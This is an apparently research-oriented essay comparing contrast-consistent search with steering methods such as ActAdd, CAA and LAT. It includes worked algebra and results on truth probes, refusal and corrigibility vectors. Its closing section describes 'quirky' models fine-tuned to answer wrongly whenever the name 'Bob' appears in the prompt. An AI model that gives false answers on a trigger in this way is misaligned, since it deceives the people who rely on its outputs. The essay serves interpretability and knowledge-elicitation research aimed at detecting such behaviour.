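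A citation shows that researchers knew of a work by the time they finished writing, but it doesn't prove influence, because they may have found the work after developing their own method. The best evidence is an explicit account of where an idea came from. Turner and colleagues give one when they trace ActAdd to their maze experiments. They also state that Li and colleagues developed a similar method independently, which suggests that the idea was easy to come up with in 2023.

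The case that CCS descends from older work is weak. Emmons noticed the method's resemblance to the gendered word pairs five months after the paper came out, but resemblance does not show where Burns and colleagues got the idea. They justified their pairs by the logic of negation, which plays no part in the older work on words or faces. At least one steering paper acknowledges that work, but this is not enough to show that both CCS and steering descend from it.

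### The order of events

The timing also rules out a story in which steering researchers rescued the pairs after critics had refuted CCS.

| Date | New methods | Criticism of CCS |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | CCS | Huben's objections |
| March 2023 | | Roger's experiments with random directions |
| May 2023 | First ActAdd results | Emmons's argument about the pairs |
| Summer 2023 | Early form of CAA; ActAdd paper (August) | Levinstein and Herrmann's tests with negations |
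| October 2023 | Representation engineering, including LAT | |
| December 2023 | CAA paper | Proof by Farquhar and colleagues |

Farquhar and colleagues published their proof in the same month as the CAA paper, two months after representation engineering and seven months after the first ActAdd results, so none of these methods can have been a response to it. Earlier doubts about CCS were public, and the steering researchers could have known about them, but they did not set out to repair CCS. Turner and colleagues present ActAdd as a way to find steering vectors with less compute than gradient descent, and Panickssery and colleagues present CAA as a less noisy version of ActAdd.

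### What CCS added

CCS still did something that the older methods had not. In the simplified model of the activations, the difference between the "Yes" and "No" texts for question i, before any averages are subtracted, is

a(x⁺) − a(x⁻) = d + 2sᵢt

Here d is the part that comes from the words "Yes" and "No", t is the part that comes from truth, and sᵢ is +1 if "Yes" is right and −1 if "No" is right. With word pairs or smiling faces, the researcher can arrange every difference to point the same way, so the average gives the direction they want. In CCS, the researcher doesn't know the signs, and if "Yes" and "No" are right equally often, the t terms cancel and the average contains only d. CCS therefore removes the average, which White kept as the smile vector, and searches for truth in what remains.

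The procedure of Bolukbasi and colleagues could already handle pairs with unknown signs. It counts each pair once in each direction, so swapping "she" and "he" would not change the line that PCA finds. But it needs pairs that differ in gender, and the researchers could choose such pairs only because they knew what the words meant.

CCS works with pairs of whole statements. It relies on a yes/no question having exactly one right answer, so it doesn't need to be told which statement is true. No such rule applies to smiles, since someone has to look at two portraits to know that exactly one shows a smile.

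CCS's most likely original contribution is a way to build pairs that are certain to differ in truth without knowing which member is true. This is also the part of CCS least useful to ActAdd and CAA, because their users already know which text is which.

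## Whether the later methods use the same construction

CCS, LAT, ActAdd and CAA all depend on the difference between two activations. They differ mainly in how they treat the average of those differences.

| Method | What differs within a pair | Labels | What happens to the mean difference | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | The answer word, and whether the text is true | None in the search | Centring removes it | A probe for reading |
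| LAT | By default, almost anything, since the pairing is random; for honesty, the instruction | A few, to choose the sign and the layer | Random order keeps it near zero; for honesty, alternating signs turn it into variance | The top principal component |
| ActAdd | Whatever separates two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate" | The choice of which prompt to steer towards | There is only one difference, so nothing to average | A steering vector |
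| CAA | The answer letter, and the behaviour it stands for | One for every question | It is the result | A steering vector |

### A worked example

A small example with invented numbers shows how much the treatment of the mean matters. Suppose that an activation has only three axes: one for the answer word, one for truth, and one for a distractor. Each question has two properties. The first, t, is +1 if the right answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". The second, h, is +1 if the word "Banana" follows the answer and −1 if "Shed" does, as in the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. Leaving out everything the two texts share, their activations are

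"Yes" text: (1, t, 1.5h)

"No" text: (−1, −t, −1.5h)

and the difference between them is (2, 2t, 3h). The four questions below cover every combination of t and h.

| Question | t | h | "Yes" minus "No" | After centring | True minus false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | (2, 2, 3) | (0, 2, 3) | (2, 2, 3) |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | (2, 2, −3) | (0, 2, −3) | (2, 2, −3) |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | (2, −2, 3) | (0, −2, 3) | (−2, 2, −3) |
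| 4 | −1 | −1 | (2, −2, −3) | (0, −2, −3) | (−2, 2, 3) |
| Mean | | | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |

The plain mean of the differences contains only the answer word. CCS's centring removes it and leaves (0, 2t, 3h). These vectors average to zero, so any method applied to them has to use how they vary. Their variance is 4 along the truth axis and 9 along the distractor axis, and the two are uncorrelated. PCA therefore returns the distractor as its top component. It puts questions 1 and 3 in one group and 2 and 4 in the other, and gets half of them right. Truth is the second component. A researcher with a few labels could identify it, but without labels there is no reason to prefer it to the first.

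The CCS loss is no better at distinguishing truth from the distractor. After centring, the "Yes" and "No" activations are exact opposites, so every direction satisfies the consistency term and only the confidence term differs between directions. With the probe length fixed at 1, the loss is 0.072 along the truth axis and 0.033 along the distractor axis. But CCS doesn't fix the length, and a longer θ can bring either loss close to zero. A probe with weight a on truth and b on the distractor classifies all four questions correctly if 2|a| > 3|b|, and follows the distractor if 2|a| < 3|b|. The random starting point can affect which kind of probe a run produces, which would explain why some CCS runs detected "Banana" and others did not.

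The last column reverses the sign of each difference where "No" is the right answer, which requires the labels. Its mean is (0, 2, 0), which lies entirely along the truth axis. CAA does this calculation, with truth as the target behaviour. ActAdd would use a single row, such as (2, 2, 3), in which truth accounts for less than a quarter of the squared length.

Labels alone do not achieve this. Suppose a researcher takes the correctly signed differences in the last column, reverses every second one, as LAT does for honesty, and then runs PCA. The mean is then zero, and the variances are 4 for the answer word, 4 for truth and 9 for the distractor. PCA again picks out the distractor, because variance is computed from squares, which lose the sign that the labels supplied. The distractor disappears only when the researcher averages the signed differences, so that its positive and negative values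 cancel. Panickssery and colleagues cite evidence that mean differences and PCA produce similar steering vectors. One would expect this when the target dominates the differences, but in this example it does not.

### Why a distractor can survive the subtraction

The subtraction cancels any feature that records the added word alone. But the third axis depends on the added word and the answer together. It is positive for "Yes" with "Banana" and for "No" with "Shed", and negative for the other two combinations. Changing the answer reverses its sign, so the subtraction doubles it. Centring does not remove it either, because half of the "Yes" texts are at +1.5 and half at −1.5, so their average is already zero.

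Truth has exactly the same form, since whether a text is true depends on both the question and the answer word, and changing the answer reverses it. In the comments on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one of Farquhar's coauthors calls truth "fundamentally an XOR in the contrast pair approach". An XOR is a condition that holds when exactly one of two others does. So no further normalization of this kind could remove the "Banana" axis on principle while keeping truth, because the two have the same algebraic form.

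Rohin Shah, a coauthor of the paper by Farquhar and colleagues, argued that real models contain such axes, even for combinations the model has no obvious use for. Marks, who wrote the post, thought this "absolutely bonkers" and ran experiments to refute it. Marks took statements about the locations of cities, along with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. After Marks centred the negated and unnegated statements separately, as CCS would, a linear probe on Llama-2-13b could no longer detect negation. But a probe could still detect the combination of the name and the negation with high accuracy, and Marks conceded that Shah had been right.

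It is unclear why probes can pick up the combination. A commenter suggested that a model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, which would be enough for a probe to detect the combination even if the model doesn't use it. It is also unclear how strong these axes usually are. In Marks's data, the combination became visible only from about the sixth principal component of the texts, so it would hardly have misled a method that uses the first. With a different model and dataset, another reader's probes were more than 90% accurate on the separate features but at most 75% accurate on the combination. A probe can reach 75% without any axis for the combination by getting three of the four cases right. However, the "Banana" results on Chinchilla show that an interaction can dominate, and the worked example assumes that it does.

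Panickssery and colleagues say that varying only the answer isolates the target behaviour while "canceling out other confounding variables". This is true of whatever the two texts in a pair share, but for anything that changes with the answer letter, CAA relies on the labels and on averaging over pairs.

### What labels can and cannot remove

In the worked example, the distractor cancels because it agrees with truth on exactly half of the questions. If it agrees on a share s of them, the labelled mean becomes

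(0, 2, 3(2s − 1))

provided that "Yes" and "No" are right equally often. At s = 75%, this is (0, 2, 1.5). More questions of the same kind would not change it, since the mean converges to the wrong vector. If a researcher used this vector to answer questions, each question would score 4t + 4.5h, and the distractor would decide wherever the two disagree. The threshold is about 72% agreement. Above that, the vector gets every question wrong on which truth and the distractor conflict. A classifier trained on the same labels could do better by giving weight to those questions, but when the two always agree, no method has anything to separate them with.

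Perfect agreement can arise by accident. If a model has one axis for truth and another for truth combined with negation, the two carry the same information on a set of statements without negations, because negation never varies, and the labels support both. The axes differ on negated statements. Marks did find that probes trained on unnegated city statements transferred less well to negated ones, although a probe trained on "Alice:" statements worked fine on "Bob:" statements. The labelled probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested fell below chance on negated facts, which would also fit this explanation.

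If one answer is right more often than the other, CCS loses part of its truth signal, whereas CAA keeps the truth signal intact but adds some of the answer word to it. When "Yes" is right for 80% of the questions and the distractor stays balanced, CAA's labelled mean is (1.2, 2, 0). When "Yes" is always right, the mean is (2, 2, 0), an even mixture of truth and the word "Yes". In that case, *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* predicts that every method in the CCS paper will do no better than guessing. CAA users can use the labels to balance the questions before starting.

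The coauthor who described truth as an XOR concludes in the same thread that contrast pairs and linear probes are useful tools, but writes, "I would basically always use these techniques in a supervised way".

### Where the pairing enters the calculation

CAA's vector is the difference between two group means, so matching the negative texts with different positive texts, such as pairing a question about slang with one about shutdown, would give exactly the same vector. The subject matter cancels because every question appears once in each group. If the two groups contained different questions, it would cancel only approximately, and better with more questions. Panickssery and colleagues say that Li and colleagues used the same mean-difference approach when they shifted activations along the vector between the means of true and false examples, a description that does not involve pairing.

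Shuffling is far more damaging to PCA. Suppose the worked example had a fourth axis for the subject of the question, with the values 5, −5, −5 and 5. With the original pairs, the subject cancels and its variance is zero. If the next question's "No" text is subtracted from each "Yes" text instead, the subject differences are 10, 0, −10 and 0. Their mean is still zero, but their variance is 50, far more than that of truth or the distractor, so the top component would be the subject. Methods that search for variance need matched texts within each pair, which is why matching matters more in CCS and its PCA variant than in CAA.

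This makes LAT's default an odd case. Zou and colleagues report that random pairings often give satisfactory results, though more variation in the target within each pair can make the outcome more consistent. For two texts drawn independently from the same set, the variance of the difference along any direction is

Var(X − X′) = 2Var(X)

Random pairing thus doubles the variance in every direction, so the directions keep the same ranking by variance. PCA on random pairs should find roughly what PCA on the individual texts would, apart from the effect of scaling all differences to the same length. LAT's success with random pairs therefore supports its templates and its choice of texts and tokens, which have to make the target concept vary more than anything else. It can't support the use of matched pairs, although LAT does use them in its experiments on honesty, which run the same text under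 two instructions.

### Sums and differences

CCS also has a consistency term that depends on the sum of the two activations, while PCA on differences, ActAdd and CAA use only the difference. Schouten and Bloem connect this to two separate tasks. The first, which suits probing, is to find a direction that separates true texts from false ones. The second, which suits steering, is to find the direction from a false text's activation to that of its true partner. They place CCS with the first task and activation addition with the second.

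The best direction for steering and the direction CCS finds coincide if the model stores its features at right angles, but not in general. Suppose that truth moves an activation along (1, 0) and the subject of the text moves it along (1, 1). The difference between the activations of paired texts points along (1, 0), which is the right direction for steering. A probe along (1, 0) would confuse truth with the subject, because the subject also changes the first number. The sum of the two activations points along (1, 1), and CCS looks for a direction perpendicular to that sum, which is (1, −1). This direction ignores the subject and still responds to truth, but it lies 45 degrees away from the best steering vector.

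Using sums can also protect CCS from a problem with PCA, which adds confidence and consistency together, so a large amount of one can make up for a lack of the other. A pair with the values 3 and 0 contributes 9 to the PCA total, while a pair at 1 and −1 contributes only 4, even though only the second pair is consistent and the CCS loss is lower for it.

Schouten and Bloem's experiments on Llama-2-7b suggest that the difference matters in practice. When they read activations at the answer token, CCS and PCA on differences were almost equally accurate on the five datasets where CCS does best. When they read the full stop after it, PCA fell to near chance on three of the five:

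| Dataset | CCS, median (%) | PCA on differences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92 | 56 |
| Cities | 98 | 51 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 53 |

Their own methods, which look for directions where the sum is small relative to the overall variation, scored between 93% and 99% on these datasets. Something other than truth must have dominated the differences at the full stop, and the sums apparently helped to exclude it. This limits Emmons's argument that the loss adds little, which relied on experiments that mostly read the end of the answer. Using the sums does not solve CCS's "Banana" problem, because an interaction that reverses exactly with the answer cancels out in the sum.

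### What each view needs

Later methods support the view that the pairs were the valuable part of CCS only if they build similar pairs and benefit from the matching. In *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, Emmons describes the first step of CCS as adding "pseudolabels" to unlabelled data, meaning that each question is paired with both answers, whether or not they are right. CAA shares this part of the construction, since it does the same with its answer letters. But the matching helps CAA only by balancing its two groups, which limits how much of CAA's success can be attributed to the pairs. Later successes would support the stronger view that CCS was right to do without labels only if the methods also left the signs of the differences unknown. CAA and ActAdd fix the signs in advance, and LAT in its default form doesn't match the texts.

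Any difference between the calculations is enough to support the view that steering vectors succeed for other reasons, and the difference is large. Given the same four questions, one calculation returns the distractor and the other returns truth.

The view that CCS and CAA both descend from older work requires only a loose definition of the construction, in which a researcher contrasts examples that differ in a chosen property and extracts a direction. Gendered word pairs and smile vectors fit that definition as well as CAA does. The CCS paper is better evidence for this view than Emmons's later remark about the resemblance. An appendix to the paper calls the PCA variant of CCS "similar in spirit" to the study of gendered words by Bolukbasi and colleagues, except that the variant needs no labels because the consistency of truth supplies the pairs. Burns and colleagues therefore knew of the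 precedent, but the comparison concerns only the PCA variant and doesn't establish that the idea for CCS came from that study.

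## What the pairs contribute to later methods and what they fail to remove

If later methods work because of matched pairs, breaking up the pairs should make those methods worse. Based on the algebra, we should expect performance to drop a lot for PCA but only a little for a mean difference over many texts. Few studies have tested this directly. Most researchers compare ways of extracting a direction from the same set of texts, which tests the labels and the averaging but not the pairing.

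### Steering without matched pairs

Zou and colleagues reported that random pairs often work well enough, and in one experiment they dropped pairs altogether. They had the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat read short descriptions of good and bad situations, then applied PCA and k-means to the individual activations. They could use the resulting directions to tell which of two situations was better and to change what the model wrote, and removing the directions reduced accuracy. The difference between "Love" and "Hate", a single contrast pair, did well on the first two tests, but removing it had no noticeable effect. The template, a prompt to consider the happiness in the scenario, mattered far more, and accuracy fell sharply without it.

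Results are less stable with a few loosely chosen texts, because the texts sometimes share a superficial feature that PCA picks up. On TruthfulQA, LAT's accuracy with the same model had a standard deviation of 4.6 points over 15 runs that used randomly chosen exam questions. Zou and colleagues got power vectors that generalized better by using labels to pair scenarios with very different amounts of power. The improvement came from the larger difference in power, not from matching the scenarios more closely in other respects.

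Another way to do without pairs is to subtract the average of ordinary text. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, start from the observation that a model's activations do not centre on zero but share a large offset. The average activation over a set of fantasy stories therefore contains the offset as well as whatever is typical of fantasy. Subtracting the average over general text removes the offset:

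v = (average over target texts) − (average over general texts)

With the subtraction, the fantasy vector in GPT-2 XL pointed towards "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical". Without it, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports all pointed towards the same five words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous".

Jorgensen and colleagues also compared their method with ActAdd on GPT-2 Small's continuations of toxic comments, after tuning the settings of each method. Their vector, built from a collection of loving texts minus the general average, produced less toxic and more positive continuations than ActAdd's "Love" minus "Hate" vector. For GPT-J, they built vectors that make the model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. Subtracting the general average raised accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% at one layer, but it did not help at every layer.

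The comparison with ActAdd compares many texts with a single pair, so the number of texts may explain the result. But it shows that the subtracted text need not be the opposite of the target text, or match it in any way. Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that ActAdd and LAT may work partly because their subtractions also remove the shared offset. If so, some of the apparent benefit of contrast pairs comes from subtracting any baseline at all. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) also steered refusal without one-to-one pairs, using the difference between the mean activations for 416 harmful instructions and 512 harmless ones from another dataset.

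Labels can also improve a method that starts without pairs. Sparse autoencoders learn their features from ordinary activations. They steered poorly, and worse than simple baselines, on *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark whose templates ask for answers to an instruction with or without a given concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that autoencoders steer almost as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. These results support the view that steering succeeds for reasons other than the pairs.

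### Exact pairs in image models

The best evidence for pairs comes from images, where a researcher can make two inputs that differ in exactly one respect. In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) added a transparent watermark to photographs, which made a classifier misidentify them. They computed directions from 500 pairs of photographs with and without the watermark, removed each direction from the activations, and measured how much of the lost accuracy was not recovered. A score of 0 means full recovery, 1 means no recovery, and anything above 1 means the removal lowered accuracy further. They ran the same test with visual noise and blur.

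| Method | Watermark, husky and cat | Watermark, church and goldfish | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on differences within pairs (LAT) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| PCA on individual images | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Mean difference | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Linear classifier (support vector machine) | 0.39 | 0.69 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The top two rows come close to isolating the effect of pairing, because both use PCA on the same kind of images from the same model. With pairs, PCA almost completely undid the damage from the watermark. On individual images, it made the damage about three times worse, presumably because the images vary much more in content than in whether they have a watermark. This result is expected from the algebra and supports Emmons's view that PCA-based methods work because of the pairs.

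The ranking of the methods reversed for noise and blur. PCA on individual images detected both perfectly, so the corruption must already have been the largest source of variation, and pairing could not improve the result. LAT did badly, possibly because the researchers always subtracted the clean image from the altered one. PCA's centring then removes most of the corruption from the differences. Zou and colleagues avoid this problem by varying the order of subtraction.

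Zaigrajew and colleagues also ran LAT on real photographs, which have no exact counterparts, and paired them at random. On CelebA, a set of face pictures labelled for attributes such as smiling, they measured how often a direction ranks a face with the attribute above one without it. LAT scored 56%, barely better than chance, compared with 83% for the mean difference and 88% for the linear classifier. They conclude that LAT works only with exact pairs. The fixed order of subtraction may also have contributed to the low score, since PCA on the individual faces reached 68%.

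Exact pairs may also reduce the number of examples needed. On the watermark images, methods such as the mean difference stabilized after 50 to 100 examples of each kind, while on CelebA they needed about 300. But this difference may also arise because a watermark is a simpler concept than most attributes of a face.

### Several directions from the same texts

Most comparisons in language models are between ways of using the texts after a researcher has collected them. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) included CCS in one such comparison in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They used LLaMA-7B and 5,918 answers to TruthfulQA questions, each labelled true or false. They trained a probe on every attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, and selected the heads whose probes were most accurate. While the model wrote its answers, they shifted the outputs of these heads along one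 of several directions, using the strength that worked best for each direction.

The score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot do well by always answering "I have no comment".

| Direction | Score (%) | Gain over no steering |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5 | |
| Random | 31.2 | 0.7 |
| CCS | 33.4 | 2.9 |
| Probe trained with labels | 34.8 | 4.3 |
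| Mean difference | 42.3 | 11.8 |

CCS used pairs of one true and one false answer to the same question, without labels showing which was which. The mean difference used the labels, ignored the pairing, and gained four times as much as CCS. This advantage came from averaging the labelled activations rather than from the labels alone, since the probe also had the labels and gained little more than CCS. If anything, the test favoured CCS, because Li and colleagues needed labels to draw a true and a false answer for each pair and to choose the sign of the direction.

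In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested whether directions computed from statements about city locations or number sizes also work on statements about Spanish words. The prompt shows two statements about Spanish words labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE" and asks the model to label a third. Adding the direction to the activations of a false statement should make the model label it true, and subtracting it from those of a true statement should do the reverse. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model is as confident in the opposite label as it would be for a statement that really has that truth value.

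| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
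| | Mean difference | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

13B and 70B are versions of LLaMA-2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters. The mean difference had the largest effect in seven of the eight comparisons, although all three methods were about equally accurate at classifying the Spanish statements. CCS and logistic regression did about equally well, even though only logistic regression had labels. The choice of method mattered much less on the larger model, where every direction could make true statements look false.

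The mean difference also has a theoretical argument in its favour. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, ask which single vector v moves each negative activation closest to its positive partner. If d is the difference within a pair and m is the average of these differences, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E‖d − v‖² = E‖d − m‖² + ‖m − v‖²

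Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v = m, so the mean difference is the best choice by this measure. Im and Li state the theorem for contrast pairs, but shuffling the partners would not change m. Matching affects only the first term, the error that no single vector can remove. The theorem also concerns distances between activations, and a smaller distance does not guarantee a larger change in behaviour.

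Im and Li then compared the methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using seven behaviours and multiple-choice pairs like those of CAA. The mean difference gave the highest average probability to the target answer for all seven. For corrigibility, that probability was 85.7% with the mean difference, 79.5% with a classifier's direction and 64.3% with PCA on the differences.

The PCA result is weaker evidence than it looks. The differences all have the positive text first, which causes the same centring problem, and Im and Li note that PCA finds nothing when all the differences are identical. They also gave the PCA vector a length of 1 and tried multipliers only up to 3, while the mean difference kept its natural length. On refusal, accuracy stayed at 64% whether they added or subtracted the PCA vector, which would happen if the vector pointed in the wrong direction or if it was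 too short.

The ranking was less clear in free-form answers. GPT-4 rated how far each vector moved the answers towards the behaviour, and the mean difference did best on four behaviours and the classifier on three. The classifier moved the ratings more on average across all seven (1.65 points against 1.09), largely because of the results for corrigibility.

These comparisons suggest that averaging labelled activations steers models better than searching for a direction without labels. They leave open whether matching helps, because most of the texts came in pairs or shared their questions. The best-performing calculation is also the one White used for smile vectors in 2016. This fits the view that steering draws more on older work than on CCS, although a method's performance cannot show where its inventors got the idea.

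### When a distractor goes with the label

Averaging works only if everything except the target is balanced between the two groups, and the CelebA faces are not balanced in this way. Zaigrajew and colleagues computed a direction for each of 39 attributes, using either the mean difference or a linear classifier. They removed it from pictures that lacked the attribute and checked whether a separate classifier could still tell men from women. Ideally, its accuracy would not change. Removing the mean difference lowered accuracy by 15.3 points on average, while removing the linear classifier's direction lowered it by 0.02. The mean differences for separate attributes were also very similar. The average cosine similarity between each vector and its nearest neighbour was 0.82 (1 would mean the same direction), compared with 0.17 for the linear classifier's directions.

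White had this problem with smiles and gender. Attributes of faces tend to occur together, and the mean difference includes all of them, whereas a classifier can learn to discount those that don't help it. So the mean difference has probably worked well in language models partly because of balanced data such as CAA's. The pairs provide that balance, though a researcher could get it in other ways.

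Pairing does not help when the distractor changes with the answer. Probability can be such a distractor, because models often assign high probability to true text. On the city statements of Marks and Tegmark, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement. For the negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model assigns high probability to "France" after "Paris is not in". Training on both kinds of statement weakens the link between truth and probability, which may be why it produced probes that generalized better. This fix requires someone to identify the distractor and add statements that separate it from truth.

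Marks and Tegmark also computed a direction from text that makes no factual claims, by comparing passages that end in a likely word with passages that end in an unlikely one. As a probe for truth, it was worse than chance on some datasets. But steering the 13-billion-parameter model with the mean difference between these passages had an effect of 0.70 at making false Spanish statements look true, almost as large as the 0.77 from statements about cities. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish statements, so this steering test cannot be used to distinguish a truth vector from a probability vector.

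CCS had the same weakness when it learned "Banana" instead of sentiment. Longer texts may make such correlations harder to remove. Citing a study of the reliability of CAA vectors by Tan and colleagues (2024), Zaigrajew and colleagues write that directions from language models are prone to spurious correlations because each text has many tokens. This was one reason they tested on images, where the model condenses each input into a single activation.

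### When a behaviour has no single direction

A steering vector can also fail even with perfectly balanced data if the model does not represent the behaviour along a single direction. Li and colleagues trained a second probe on the same attention head, with its direction at right angles to the first. The second probe still did better than chance, which they took as a sign that the model represents truth along several dimensions.

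In *The Geometry of Truth*, adding the opposites of the training statements sometimes strengthened the effect of the mean difference and sometimes weakened it. Combining city statements with their negations raised the effect on the 13-billion-parameter model from 0.77 to 0.85 for false statements and from 0.90 to 0.97 for true ones. But combining "larger than" with "smaller than" statements lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26 for false statements and from 0.79 to 0.53 for true ones. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising, since the combined statements gave more accurate probes.

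The paper's plots suggest an explanation that it does not offer. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separate in one direction for "larger than" and in the opposite direction for "smaller than". Suppose that truth moves the activation along w + u for "larger than" and along w − u for "smaller than". The mean difference over both is then w, because u cancels. If u caused much of the change in the model's output, the combined vector would steer the model less, even if w is a better guide to truth. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds of statement separate in the same direction, and combining them made almost no difference (0.67 against 0.66 for false statements). More pairs of the same kind would not help the smaller model, because u would still cancel.

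In *SwordBench*, several methods detected noise and blur perfectly, but removing the single direction a method found restored less than a tenth of the lost accuracy in most cases.

The unreliability of steering is partly predictable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines CAA vectors on 36 datasets, each with 500 positive and 500 negative training examples. Steering was more reliable on datasets where the two groups of activations were further apart relative to their spread. This held whether separation was measured using the steering vector or the direction of either of two classifiers. A researcher could therefore check the separation before steering. Checking whether the vector moves the negative activations onto the positive ones would be less useful, because adding the mean difference always makes the two averages coincide.

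A vector can also help on some inputs and do harm on others. Im and Li found that, on questions where the model already preferred the target answer, adding the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer by 7 to 53 points for all seven behaviours, whereas the classifier's direction raised it slightly for all seven. They argue that there is no reason to expect a vector built to move negative examples to where the positive ones are to improve examples that are already there.

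However, drops this large are hard to reconcile with the paper's main results. The PCA vector barely affected refusal, so the unsteered model presumably preferred the right answer on about 64% of the refusal questions. If the mean difference lowered that figure by 33.5 points, its overall average could be at most about 79%, but the reported average is 87.5%. The two sets of figures may come from different steering strengths.

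### When a good probe steers badly

In Zou and colleagues' experiments, the most accurate probe for utility barely steered the model, and the results on truth show the same pattern. Marks and Tegmark attribute this pattern to features that are not at right angles to truth. These features shift a classifier's direction away from the line along which the model represents truth, as in the earlier example with CCS. The mean difference stays on that line if the other features are balanced between true and false statements.

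They also show how to turn the mean difference into a direction suited to classifying similar data, by multiplying it by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how features vary together within each group. With unlimited data and equal covariance in the two groups, logistic regression finds this same direction. The same labelled texts can therefore yield one direction for reading and another for steering, and neither depends on how the texts are paired.

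A method can also steer a model well without reading it well. On the watermark images, LAT removed the damage better than the other methods in the table, but it scored among the lowest at detecting the watermark. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that accuracy at detecting a concept is a poor substitute for testing the effect of removing it.

### Larger models

If steering works only on small models, the question of what the pairs contribute loses much of its practical interest. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, applied CAA to chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They added the refusal vector at each layer in turn and recorded the largest change in how often the model chose to refuse. The effect shrank with size, and they fitted it with the curve

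y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest, so nearly all of the decline comes between the two smaller models. A curve with three adjustable constants can generally pass through any three points of this kind, which means that the fit says little about models of other sizes.

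Ali and colleagues suggest that the additional computation in a larger model drowns out the vector. They leave stronger vectors and changes at several layers to future work, so the larger models may only have needed a stronger intervention. They also tested only refusal, which safety training had already made common. Steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it at every model size, perhaps because the refusal rate could fall further than it could rise.

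The experiments on truth do not show the same decline. Between 13 and 70 billion parameters, the effect of the direction found by logistic regression on city statements rose from 0.13 to 0.55 for false statements and from 0.19 to 0.99 for true ones. The effect of the mean-difference direction fell from 0.77 to 0.58 for false statements and stayed at about 0.9 for true ones. Whether steering weakens with model size therefore seems to depend on the behaviour and on how the researcher extracts the direction.

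### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect of matching in a language model. Shuffling the partners leaves CAA's vector unchanged, so a researcher would have to compare a vector from matched questions with one from positive and negative texts that use different questions. The labels, number of texts, balance of answer letters, layer and vector length should be the same for both vectors.

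The number of texts should then vary, because it ought to determine how much matching matters for a mean difference. In the earlier example, the subject of a question shifts the activation by 5 in either direction and truth contributes 2 to the labelled mean. Matching the questions cancels the subject's effect exactly, while using N different questions in each group leaves a random error with a standard deviation of 5√(2/N). That is 7.1 for a single text in each group, 2.2 for ten and 0.4 for 290, the number of pairs CAA used for corrigibility. By this calculation, matching would be essential with a single text in each group, as in ActAdd, useful with ten, and nearly irrelevant with hundreds.

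The same experiment should include PCA on the differences, with the sign of every second difference reversed so that centring does not remove the target. If matching still improves PCA with hundreds of texts but does not improve the mean difference, the pairs would be the valuable part of CCS and its PCA variant but would not explain why CAA works. If matching also improves the mean difference at that size, the subject of a question must affect the activations in a way that averaging does not remove, and the case for the pairs would be much stronger than it is now.

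## Whether the original aim was advanced

Burns and colleagues designed CCS to extract a model's knowledge on questions that nobody can reliably label. Better steering vectors do not advance this aim, so a strong vindication of CCS would need progress on reading. Since 2023, some researchers have kept the contrast pairs and added labels from cases that humans can judge, while others have continued without labels and changed the objective they optimize.

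### Models that learned to be wrong

Burns and colleagues knew of no suitable model whose output was false while its activations held the right answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight open models on each of 12 datasets. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic error when it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts sums whose first digit is one too high, such as 40 + 25 = 75.

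The main experiment simulates a researcher who can check only easy questions. The researcher uses correct labels to train a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, then applies it to the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. Mallen and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one (0.5 is chance). On average, a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the correct answers, and a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The table shows how much of this gap each method recovered on Bob's hard questions.

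| Probe | Training questions | Labels used | Gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones | All | 75 |
| Mean difference on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones | All | 72 |
| Mean difference on single texts | Alice's easy ones | All | 69 |
| Logistic regression on single texts | Alice's easy ones | All | 68 |
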